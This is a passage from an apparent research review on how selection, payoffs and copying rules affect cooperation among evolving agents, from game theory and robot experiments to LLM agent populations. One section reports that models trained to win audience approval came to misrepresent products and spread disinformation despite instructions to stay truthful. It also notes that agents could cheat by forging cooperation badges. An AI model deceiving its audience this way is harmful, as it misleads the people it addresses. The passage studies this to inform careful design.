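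When R, the reward for mutual cooperation, was below 4, as it is in the standard game, selfish agents took over even though every agent could see which others were altruistic. When R was above 4, cooperation evolved even in populations that began entirely selfish. At R = 4 the order of the two thresholds reverses, and above it agents can cooperate selectively with other cooperators. Cooperation was still unstable, because conditional cooperators sometimes withheld cooperation from each other. Unconditional cooperators therefore out-earned them and spread, which let defectors back in. A designer who can raise this reward may gain more by doing so than by making agents' motives transparent.

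Agents that maximise the joint payoff are also indifferent to how it is divided, so a selfish partner can take nearly all of it (*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, 2023). Agents that maximise the joint payoff only when matched with their own type fare better, but they must be able to recognise that type.

### Disliking inequality

An agent that dislikes inequality loses utility when it earns less than others and also when it earns more. For two players, the usual formula is

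own payoff − a × (amount by which it is behind) − b × (amount by which it is ahead)

The a term works like envy and the b term like guilt. In the same prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5b and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates if b is at least 2/5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5a and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. This makes the agent a conditional cooperator, which no value of α would do in this game. It still has to guess what its partner will do, and two such agents will both defect if each expects the other to defect.

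Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this objective to agents that learned by trial and error in two small video games. Each game had five players, who earned one point for every apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from a water source, which earns them no points. In Harvest, apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Players could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the player imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

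Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning. But guilt worked only if guilty agents made up most of the group, and Hughes and colleagues call such agents "quite exploitable". Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fines don't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining players that took too many, though the fines destroyed much of the group's gain. The better objective therefore depends on whether a dilemma requires agents to contribute or to hold back.

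Hughes and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of rewarding every learner with the group's total, partly because it produces lazy agents. An agent that does nothing still collects a reward when its teammates do well, so its reward is a poor signal of which of its own actions helped, and the signal gets worse as the group grows.

### Evolving the motivation

Hughes and colleagues had to choose a and b by hand. A follow-up at DeepMind, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), used the same two games but found the motivation through selection.

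The program drew five players for each 1,000-step game from a population of 50 agents, each with two neural networks. The policy network chose moves and learned continually from reward over many games. The reward network, which had only two hidden units, took in how much each of the five players had recently earned and added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward. It therefore determined how other players' success affected the agent's reward. Selection changed the reward networks more slowly, by copying them with small random alterations, and only after they had been in use for 4 million steps, long enough to give a fair measure of their fitness.

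The experiment varied who played with whom and whether players had their own reward networks:

| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total reward near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similar agents together | None | Same as with random matching |
| Similar agents together | One per agent | Very high in both games |
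| Random | One shared by all five players | About as high |

With random matching and separate networks, motivations mostly evolved to be selfish, as expected from the α example. Matching similar agents had no effect by itself, because without a reward network the agents had no social motivation for selection to act on. Combining this matching with a reward network worked, but it required a reliable measure of cooperativeness, and the measures used were crude. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, which could be true of an incompetent agent as well as a restrained one.

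Sharing the reward network removed the need for that measure. All five players in each game received the same reward network, and its fitness was the group's total return. The policy networks still competed on individual returns. A shared reward network can't spread by making one player exploit the others, because its fitness includes their losses as well as that player's gain.

The two games also produced different motivations. In Cleanup, agents needed only to value other players' rewards, while Harvest led to a more complex network, with large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to evolve motivations instead of designing them. Their agents could see each other's rewards perfectly, which agents from different firms usually can't.

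### Written objectives under selection

More recent work evolves motivations written in plain language. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses evolution to search for good sets of rules, with an LLM producing the variations. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) evolves the rules of two opposing factions against each other. The models' weights stay fixed, and people can read the evolved rules.

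Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks how long a generous rule lasts once agents are competing to expand. In his simulation 100 farms, all run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in growth. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms close. New ones take their place and inherit the constitution of a farm that invested, with larger investors more likely to be the parent. The agents also revise their constitutions every round. All farms in a run began with the same text, and each row below adds to the one above it:

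| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to humans | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse farms that don't screen their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Also share less and trade more freely when others share little | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

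The plain altruistic rule eroded fastest. Refusing selfish partners slowed the decline but also prevented productive trades, so humans received a larger share of the beer under the third constitution than under the second, but hardly any more beer. By the last 20 rounds, their share had fallen to about 6% under each of the first three constitutions. The fourth did better throughout, though it also declined.

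Chassang's model helps to explain why strict enforcement fails. If enforcers give away half their output and trade only with each other, selfish farms grow faster than enforcers once a third of the population is selfish. The last constitution is meant to prevent this by having farms give less when generous farms are in the minority. Besides selection, rewrites of the constitutions probably contributed to the decline. Each round, every farm had a one-in-four chance that the program would pick a slot in its constitution and have the model write a new principle there, based only on the latest round's results. Such rewrites would weaken a promise to humans even if every farm were equally likely to be copied.

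### An individual or a collective goal

A designer of LLM agents can change the objective with one sentence. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested the effect of such a change in a 30-round simulation with five agents running on different small models. Agents use energy for every token they generate, with larger models using more per token, and gain it by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates energy to it. One version of the prompt included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your own energy," and the other included "Your goal is to maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined." Everything else was the same, including the questions available in each of five runs.

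No agent donated under the individual goal. The three smallest models stayed active throughout and earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for each unit they spent. The two larger models earned at most about half of what they spent and shut down in every run.

Under the collective goal, one of the small agents used 29% of its turns to donate, and three others used between 3% and 13%. Almost all the donations went to the two larger models. The larger models stayed active longer, but two of the small agents now shut down in some runs, and no agent earned more than it spent. Total active rounds across the five agents rose only from 109 to 112, out of a possible 150.

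The donors were following their instruction, but donating was probably a poor way to achieve its goal. The two larger models earned back only 36% and 45% of what they spent, so most of the energy sent to them was lost, and each donation took a turn the donor could have used to earn energy. One small agent that rarely donated also became less efficient, because it attempted more hard questions, which it usually got wrong.

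The agents' surroundings mattered as much as their goal. When Hansen and colleagues charged all models the same low price per token, no agent shut down and no agent donated under either instruction. The study used small models, five runs per condition and one wording of each goal, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the contrast between no donations and frequent ones is clear. The simulation didn't copy any agents, but an operator who used it to breed agents by copying those with the most energy would be selecting against donors.

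### Altruists and selfish agents sharing a lake

Agents can also show too much restraint. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents fish from a shared lake. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount every round and starved if its balance fell below zero. The lake held up to 300 fish, and the stock regrew fastest when half full. By the growth formula, the lake could sustain a catch of at most 15 fish a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

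The researchers began with simple rule-based agents in groups of ten, with 100 runs per condition. Altruists started by fishing at 20–50% of full effort and selfish agents at 70–100%. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh lake, where selfish groups overfished. In the rich lake, half-and-half groups lasted longest. Selfish groups came next, ahead of altruistic ones, which sometimes starved with fish still available. Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixed groups gave agents more varied behavior to imitate. The two types also differed in how likely they were to punish. According to the text, altruists punish overfishing more, but the parameter table gives them a much lower chance of punishing than selfish agents, so it's hard to say how much of the result comes from restraint alone.

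Each LLM agent started with a short personal norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Seven models each played ten runs per condition, with a limit of 50 rounds. In the harsh lake, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started with altruistic norms, while smaller models collapsed early with either type of norm. In the rich lake, smaller models often did better with selfish norms, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Mixed groups had no consistent advantage. The LLM agents could see how their peers were doing but didn't copy strategies directly, and they tended to keep their initial norms.

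The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of norm. In the rich lake, differences between models accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruists and selfish agents accounted for about 2%. In the harsh lake, the mix had no significant overall effect, though it affected some models more than others. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is of little use now, but a designer who changes the underlying model should expect to need to retest the objective.

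### How to tell that a cooperative objective is failing

Agents that follow a collective instruction may be supporting partners that don't. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, run with little reasoning, as too cooperative. Agents trained only to maximise their own reward learned to exploit it. An assessor can detect this by comparing the cooperative agents' rewards with their partners', since the group's total may still look healthy. The paper reports more success with AdAlign, a training method that leaves agents pursuing their own reward but teaches them to punish greedy partners. A fixed agent trained this way resisted exploitation by a greedy one that kept learning to play against it.

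Over-cooperation is easy to miss when group success is the only measure. In a collective-risk game, players pay into a common fund and risk losing what they have left if the fund misses its target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that LLM agents can reach the target while wasting much of their money. It is more useful to measure how much they paid beyond what the target required. In the Energy Society, the equivalent would be how much energy each donation eventually brought back.

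Gupta and colleagues measure use of a shared resource by dividing the group's catch by the largest catch the lake can sustain. A ratio above 1 means overfishing. A ratio well below 1 is harmless while the stock recovers, but wastes the resource if it persists while agents go hungry. In the rich lake, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled at a low ratio, and their groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 cautiously raised its catch after the stock had stabilised, and its groups often reached the 50-round limit.

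## Choosing whether individuals or groups are copied

Altruists die out when an operator copies agents according to their individual payoffs and pairs them at random. A designer can change either how agents are chosen for copying or how they are grouped. Under group selection, the operator scores whole teams and copies agents from the best ones. Under kin selection, the operator still scores individuals but fills each team with copies of the same agent, so helpers benefit agents with the same instructions. Researchers have tried both methods on evolving robots, separately and together.

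### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping. Suppose helping lowers an agent's fitness by c and raises its partner's by b. Helpers make up a share p of a large population. An agent's partner is a copy of itself with probability r, and otherwise a random agent.

A helper always pays c. It receives help whenever its partner is a copy, and also when a random partner happens to be a helper. An agent that never helps pays nothing and receives help only from random partners. Their average payoffs are:

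helper: b × [r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-helper: b × (1 − r)p

The help from random partners is the same for both and cancels, which leaves a difference of rb − c. Helping therefore spreads when

r × b > c

This is Hamilton's rule. Because p has dropped out, a single helper has the same advantage as a helper in a population full of them.

For artificial agents, c and b must be measured in whatever determines which agents are copied. If an operator copies agents by revenue, giving away computing time is a cost only to the extent that it lowers the giver's revenue. The third term, r, is relatedness, meaning how much more alike interacting agents are in what they inherit than agents drawn at random. Relatedness usually comes from common ancestry, but the rule doesn't require it. Anything the whole population shares doesn't add to relatedness, so in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues,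 two agents with unrelated prompts had a relatedness of about zero even though they ran on the same model.

Suppose a sales agent can pass a lead to its partner, which lowers its own earnings by 2 and raises the partner's by 5. Helping then spreads only if r exceeds 2/5. If the scheduler pairs agents with their own copies half the time, a helper earns 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 more per round than a non-helper. If it does so only a quarter of the time, the helper earns 0.75 less, and helping disappears.

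In the prisoner's dilemma, the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the partner does, so there are two thresholds for r. With the usual payoffs, a rare cooperator averages 3r while the defectors around it earn 1, so it can invade once r exceeds 1/3. A rare defector averages 5 − 4r while the cooperators around it earn 3, so the cooperators keep it out only if r exceeds 1/2. Between those values, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

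Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness, the general theory that Hamilton built around the rule. Recent critics say that it fails to predict the outcome of selection on whole organisms and that textbooks should replace it. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that the supposed problems come from misunderstandings. The derivation above doesn't depend on who is right, since it only compares average payoffs under a stated matching rule.

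### What group selection requires

Within any one group, a defector in the public goods game earns more than a cooperator. Cooperators can still gain ground overall if groups differ enough. Take two groups of ten agents, with contributions multiplied by k = 3, and let each agent leave copies in proportion to its payoff:

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
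| Cooperator's payoff | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 on average |
| Defector's payoff | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 on average |
| Cooperators among the copies | 74% | 9% | 51% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. Group A earns 26 in total and group B earns 14, so group A leaves nearly twice as many copies, most of which are cooperators.

How different the groups must be follows from the payoff formula. Let F be the share of the population's variation that lies between groups instead of within them. Cooperators gain when

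k × F > 1

Here F is 0.3² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, and 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, just above the required 1. With k = 2, the defectors would win. If the ten members of each group came together at random, F would be about 1/10 and k would have to exceed 10, at which point an agent would get back more than it contributed anyway.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists kin selection and group selection as separate mechanisms. In this game, a cooperator gives up 1 and its group gains k. The two mechanisms amount to the same calculation here because F is relatedness measured over the whole group, including the agent itself.

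The gain to cooperators lasts only if the groups stay different. If groups A and B continue as they are, defectors eventually take over both. If the operator reassigns all the agents to groups at random, F drops to about 1/10 at the next step. The operator therefore has to start new groups regularly, each from one or a few parents, and limit movement between them.

Selection on groups can be powerful when these conditions hold. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014) describes a classic experiment in which Wade selected groups of flour beetles for either large or small size. After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the large line and 20 in the small line. Groups can also form without anyone assigning them. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruists form colonies that reproduce more often and die less often. Group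 selection can also produce abilities that are useful only to a group. Knoester, McKinley and Ofria used it to evolve populations of self-replicating programs that could elect a leader and replace it when it was terminated.

### Testing the rule on robots

Biologists can rarely test Hamilton's rule quantitatively, because they can't measure an altruistic act's cost to the animal performing it or its benefit to the recipient. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used simulated robots, for which they could set the cost, the benefit and the relatedness.

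Each group had eight small wheeled robots and eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres across. A robot had to find an item and push it to the white wall. A neural network controlled each robot, and the network's 33 connection weights were the robot's genes. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept a delivered item or shared it. A robot gained c for keeping an item. If it shared the item, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split b equally.

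The researchers set relatedness by cloning. A group's relatedness is very nearly the share of its 28 possible pairs in which the two robots are clones:

| Copies of each type in the group | Pairs that are clones | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight different | 0 of 28 | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 7 of 28 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 15 of 28 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 21 of 28 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 28 of 28 | 1 |

They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Each robot left copies in proportion to its own payoff and competed for places with the whole population, not just its own group.

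The rule predicted the outcome in every case. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. At the lowest ratio, where keeping an item was worth a hundredth of what sharing it gave the others, robots at all four positive levels of relatedness shared heavily, while unrelated robots shared almost nothing. Where r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping. The average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, but the levels in individual populations drifted far apart.

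Hamilton's rule held in the evolved robots even though their genes violated two assumptions of his original derivation, that genes have small effects and that they act independently. When Waibel and colleagues mutated single genes in the robots, over 40% of the mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on another.

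The experiment was an easy test of the rule in two other ways, though. The cost and benefit of sharing did not depend on what the other robots did, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they do. A robot that could already forage needed only a change in one output to become an altruist.

### Copying the best robots or the best teams

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that compared the designer's options directly. The experiment evolved teams of ten robots that foraged for tokens. A robot could push a small token alone and earned 1 point for it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. A large token was therefore worth ten times as much to the team, but a robot scored higher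 than its teammates if it collected small tokens and left the large ones to them.

Teams consisted either of clones or of unrelated robots, and the program copied either the best individuals or members of the best teams. Each combination faced three tasks, with 100 teams, 300 generations and 20 runs each time:

| Tokens in the arena | Clones | Unrelated, best individuals copied | Unrelated, best teams copied |
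|---|---|---|---|
| Six small | Good | Best | Worst |
| Four large | Best | Worse | Equally poor |
| Six small, four large | Best, mostly large tokens | Worse, mostly small tokens | Equally poor overall, but mostly large tokens |

When the arena held only large tokens, the clones' best scores were up to 70% higher than those of the unrelated teams.

Choosing between copying individuals and copying teams made no difference for clones, because every member of a team carried the same genes, but it changed what unrelated robots collected. Copying the best individuals produced robots that took most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Copying from the best teams removed the advantage of leaving the work to others, but it improved the robots inefficiently, since the program copied poor foragers in good teams and often passed over good foragers in poor teams. The program also assigned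 the offspring to new teams at random, so a successful combination of robots never stayed together.

A designer who can see which agents did the work can reward only those agents. When Waibel and colleagues gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, instead of 1 point to all ten, unrelated robots evolved to collect mostly large tokens even though the program copied individuals. When the researchers switched back to rewarding the whole team at generation 300, cooperation collapsed, and by generation 500 the robots were collecting mostly small tokens and earning less. Clones still did better than unrelated robots rewarded individually, possibly because each clone had to coordinate with only one type of teammate.

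### Why reciprocity did not evolve

Reciprocity should offer unrelated agents another route to cooperation. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) looked for it in simulated robots that foraged in pairs. Occasionally a robot got stuck and changed colour. Its partner could free it five times faster than it could free itself, but lost foraging time by doing so.

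Each robot was paired with its clone in one condition and with a random member of the population in the other. Each condition had 100 robots, 500 generations and 10 runs. Clones evolved to stop foraging and help a stuck partner. Unrelated robots evolved to avoid a stuck partner, so they helped less often than they would have by chance.

André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory input that recorded how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations, none of the 10 populations had evolved reciprocity. The robots were capable of it, since the researchers could breed reciprocators by rewarding robots directly for conditional help. Reciprocity was also advantageous once enough robots practised it. When the researchers added about one bred reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

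Reciprocity was hard to evolve from selfishness because the closest reciprocator found differed from a selfish robot by 15 mutations, and robots with only some of these mutations did badly. Some focused so much on their partner that they neglected to forage, and others collided with it and couldn't get away. Starting with robots that always helped didn't work either, because selection removed the helping before it could become conditional. A designer who wants reciprocity in such a population has to build reciprocators and introduce them.

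Even cooperation that benefits everyone can be hard to reach. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016, *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*) simulated pairs of robots that hunted hares and stags. A robot got 50 for a hare. Each robot got 500 for a stag if both were there when it was caught, but a robot on its own got nothing for one. Hunting stags together is not altruism, because once both partners do it, neither gains by switching to hares.

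Robot populations that started as hare hunters evolved cooperation in 1 of 30 runs (3%) with unrelated partners and in 6 of 30 (20%) with clones. In a conventional model with the same rewards, where a single gene switched a hunter from hares to stags, cooperation evolved in all 30 runs. The robots had to coordinate as well as switch targets. Successful pairs circled each other so that each kept its partner in view while both closed in on a stag. This behavior required several mutations that gave no benefit until the partner had them too. Cloning gives both partners the same mutations at once, but it doesn't make the right combination any more likely to arise.

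Reducing the number of prey helped somewhat. With 6 prey in the arena instead of 18, robots more often met at the same animal by accident, and stags made up over 30% of the catch in 9 of 30 runs. Cooperation never evolved with 30 prey.

### Cheating relatives and false badges

Relatives can cheat as well. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, using Avida, a platform on which self-replicating programs mutate and compete for space. Each program could make up to 100 donations, each of which took 5 units of energy from the donor and gave 50 to a neighbour. More energy let a program run faster and so copy itself sooner.

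Programs that could donate to their parents and offspring evolved to do so nearly 100 times. Clune and colleagues explain why less generous relatives didn't undermine this. A program that gives less than its relatives do receives more than it gives, so its descendants replace its closest relatives. Those descendants can then receive only from each other, and more generous families outgrow them.

The researchers also tried a green beard, biologists' term for a marker that identifies altruists regardless of kinship. Any program that had made at least one green-beard donation qualified to receive them. This looked more accurate than kinship, but programs made few such donations. When the researchers raised the qualifying number to 25, 50 and then 100, donations rose to roughly that number and no further. Without a fixed minimum, high levels of donation evolved only when programs donated solely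 to others that had donated exactly as often as they had. A badge for cooperative agents should therefore show how much an agent contributes, not just that it qualifies.

Avida tested every new program and gave the marker only to those that passed. Agents that recognise each other by a vendor's name or a phrase in a prompt have no such check. A variant that copies the phrase and withholds help gains b without losing c. Among agents with the phrase, help then reaches impostors as often as helpers, so relatedness within that set is zero and the impostors spread. A designer can avoid this problem by assigning clones to teams, as with the foraging robots, because the agents then don't have to recognise their relatives.

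### The costs of uniform teams

Clone teams explore fewer sets of genes. In the 2009 experiment, a team of ten clones tested only one, compared with ten for a mixed team. This appears to be why mixed teams won when the arena held only small tokens, since their advantage vanished once the researchers equalised the number of sets tested. Waibel and colleagues recommend using many clone teams to keep the population varied even though each team is uniform. They call clones a safe choice when it is unclear how much cooperation a task needs, but they didn't test tasks that reward specialists.

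Clones also share their faults. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe predator robots that became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, because they usually made a catch before reaching one. In a team of clones, every member would have such a fault, and no teammate could compensate for it when conditions changed.

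Partly uniform teams may be a reasonable compromise. The group of eight with three, three and two copies has a relatedness of 0.25, which is enough to sustain help when the recipient gains more than four times what the helper loses.

### From simple robots to capable agents

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, concludes that evolved robots are valuable for testing and generating hypotheses but have serious limitations for deeper questions about evolution. The results about incentives are the most likely to carry over to software agents. Hamilton's rule requires only inherited behaviour and differences in copying, and it held for robots that could neither remember past encounters nor recognise kin.

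The results about how hard cooperation is to discover carry over less well to LLM agents. An LLM agent can write a working tit-for-tat strategy in one rewrite, so the 15 mutations are irrelevant. When André and Nolfi modelled reciprocity as a single mutation away from selfishness, cooperation rose and fell in cycles in small populations and predominated in large ones. The game theory may therefore describe LLM agents better than it described the robots. The same ability also makes it easier for agents to discover ways to cheat, including forging badges.

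Copies of an LLM agent may also be less alike than cloned robots. Two agents with the same prompt can behave differently after different conversations, and if one stops helping, the relatedness calculated from their prompts overstates how often help is returned. Any evolved agent may also rely on peculiarities of the environment in which it evolved and do much worse elsewhere, as Floreano and Keller warn. One remedy they describe is to measure fitness in several environments that differ in relevant ways.

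## Checking what users and markets select for

During development, the designer decides which agents to copy, but after release, customers, managers and users determine which agents spread. Customers renew or cancel, managers drop agents that cost too much, and users adopt the assistants their colleagues seem happy with. These people may never think about whether the agents cooperate.

A designer can find out what users and markets select for in three steps: list what makes an agent more or less likely to be copied, measure which other traits correlate with those factors, and run a comparison in which agents are copied at random. The arithmetic market described at the beginning shows why all three steps are necessary.

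### Two payment rules

Pilgrim and colleagues ran that market under two payment rules. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Under one rule, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, while under the other they instead paid 1 unit for every token they produced. The problems were hard to solve in one step, for example (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

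To break even, an agent must get at least 80% of its answers right under the fines, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer under the token charges. The first agents got 37% right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so under either rule the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt in about five rounds.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of the control that removed agents and chose parents at random. The averages for the first and last of the 25 rounds were:

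| | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random copying | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The changes in both markets were statistically significant, and every run with fines ended with higher accuracy than every run with token charges. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts ever learned the payment rule.

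With fines, the prompts came to include lines such as "Double-check your calculations". With token charges, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". An operator who periodically reads the surviving prompts could notice such a change without statistics.

The token charge also removed most of the variety. By the last round, descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the population on average, compared with 47% in the market with fines. If the operator had then started fining errors, there would have been few careful prompts left to copy.

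### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. A model that writes out its working gets more sums right but uses more tokens, so removing the wordy prompts also removed the accurate ones. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for traits that change together because of a shared cause. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

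If selection acts directly on only one trait, the expected change in the other is

change in unpriced trait = (covariance of the two traits ÷ variance of the priced trait) × change in priced trait

where the covariance and variance count only inherited differences. The ratio is the slope of the line through a scatter plot of agents, with the priced trait on the horizontal axis. The correlation was nearly as strong in the random-copying control (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from the market. A designer could therefore have found it before opening the market.

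The slope is only a rough guide to how far the second trait will move. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each token saved in the token market, but rose by about 0.4 points for each token added in the control. The change may have been slower in the token market because accuracy was approaching zero.

The token market paid for every answer without checking it, which made the collapse possible. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do worse where customers verify the work, but point out that many customers can't or don't. They did not test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors. Their agents also didn't trade or communicate, and all ran on one model.

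They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that showing the working improves accuracy. Other correlations are harder to foresee. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. A second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

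Another model then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the models were prompted to stay truthful. One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama, whose disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The same audience can therefore increase a trait that isn't directly rewarded in one model and reduce it in another.

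Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more persuasive, yet under the first training method the share with misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Audiences simply rewarding deception doesn't explain this well. The comparison was with untrained models, so part of the increase may come from the training itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to test this.

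### Separating selection from mutation bias

The random-copying control serves the same purpose for a population of prompts. Accuracy rose by 57 points under fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the control. Without the control, a designer would credit selection with the whole 57-point rise. If the rise in the control came from a mutation bias and not chance, a likely cause is that a model asked to rewrite a prompt "with variation" tends to add advice about working carefully.

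It is safer to compare each market's last round with the control's last round than with its own first round:

| | Change in accuracy since first round | Difference from control in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | +57 points | +27 points |
| Charge for tokens | −27 points | −57 points |

The simpler comparison may thus overstate the effect of the fines and understate the effect of the token charge. Both differences from the control are significant. However, token use in the market with fines does not differ significantly from the control, so the longer answers in that market may not be a result of selection.

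The control replaced two agents every round, which matches the token market, but the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. Rewriting therefore had more than twice as many opportunities to change the control, which probably exaggerates the mutation bias in that comparison. A better control would replace as many agents each round as the market it is compared with.

Mutation bias also differs between models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), LLMs passed texts along a chain, each rewriting what it received. Small biases built up, and the texts drifted towards typical levels of toxicity, positivity and difficulty without any selection. The drift depended on the model and its instructions, so a designer who changes either needs a new control.

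An earlier experiment on cooperation shows how hard the results are to interpret without one. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play the donor game. In each round, agents met in pairs, and one of them could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how much the recipient had last given. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined them. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

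Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those on GPT-4o became less generous. But cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those two runs had donated 44% and 47% of their resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three.

There is some evidence that selection favoured generosity among the Claude agents. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But the newcomers may explain much of the trend. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out a mutation bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their control partly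 for this reason. The agents in the donor game also knew that the best half would survive, so newcomers could plan for selection, which the arithmetic agents could not do.

An operator can get a first estimate of the two effects from ordinary records, by splitting the change from one generation to the next:

change in average = (survivors' average − old average) + (new average − survivors' average)

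The first bracket is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of adding newcomers. Suppose agents donate 40% on average, the six survivors donate 42%, and the six newcomers donate 50%. The new average is 46%. Selection accounts for two points of the six-point rise, and the newcomers account for the other four. Biologists use a more general version called the Price equation.

The split assumes that survivors keep behaving as they did. Survivors may change their behavior in the donor game, because how much an agent gives depends on what others have given. Vallinder and Hughes therefore suggest testing new agents against a fixed set of opponents.

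Their ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* finds OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four models tested, although in a different game.

### Users who copy whoever earns more

Mutation bias can't explain the results of the simulation of 512 users by Willis and colleagues. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote all the strategies in advance, so no model rewrote anything while the population evolved. Random changes to a user's set-up were equally likely to go in either direction, so without selection the share of users with the Collective instruction would have averaged 50%.

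Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into computer code. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game. A user who copied a peer received a fresh strategy from the set for that peer's model and instruction. Developers can inspect the code before release, and using code also made it practical to run games with dozens of players.

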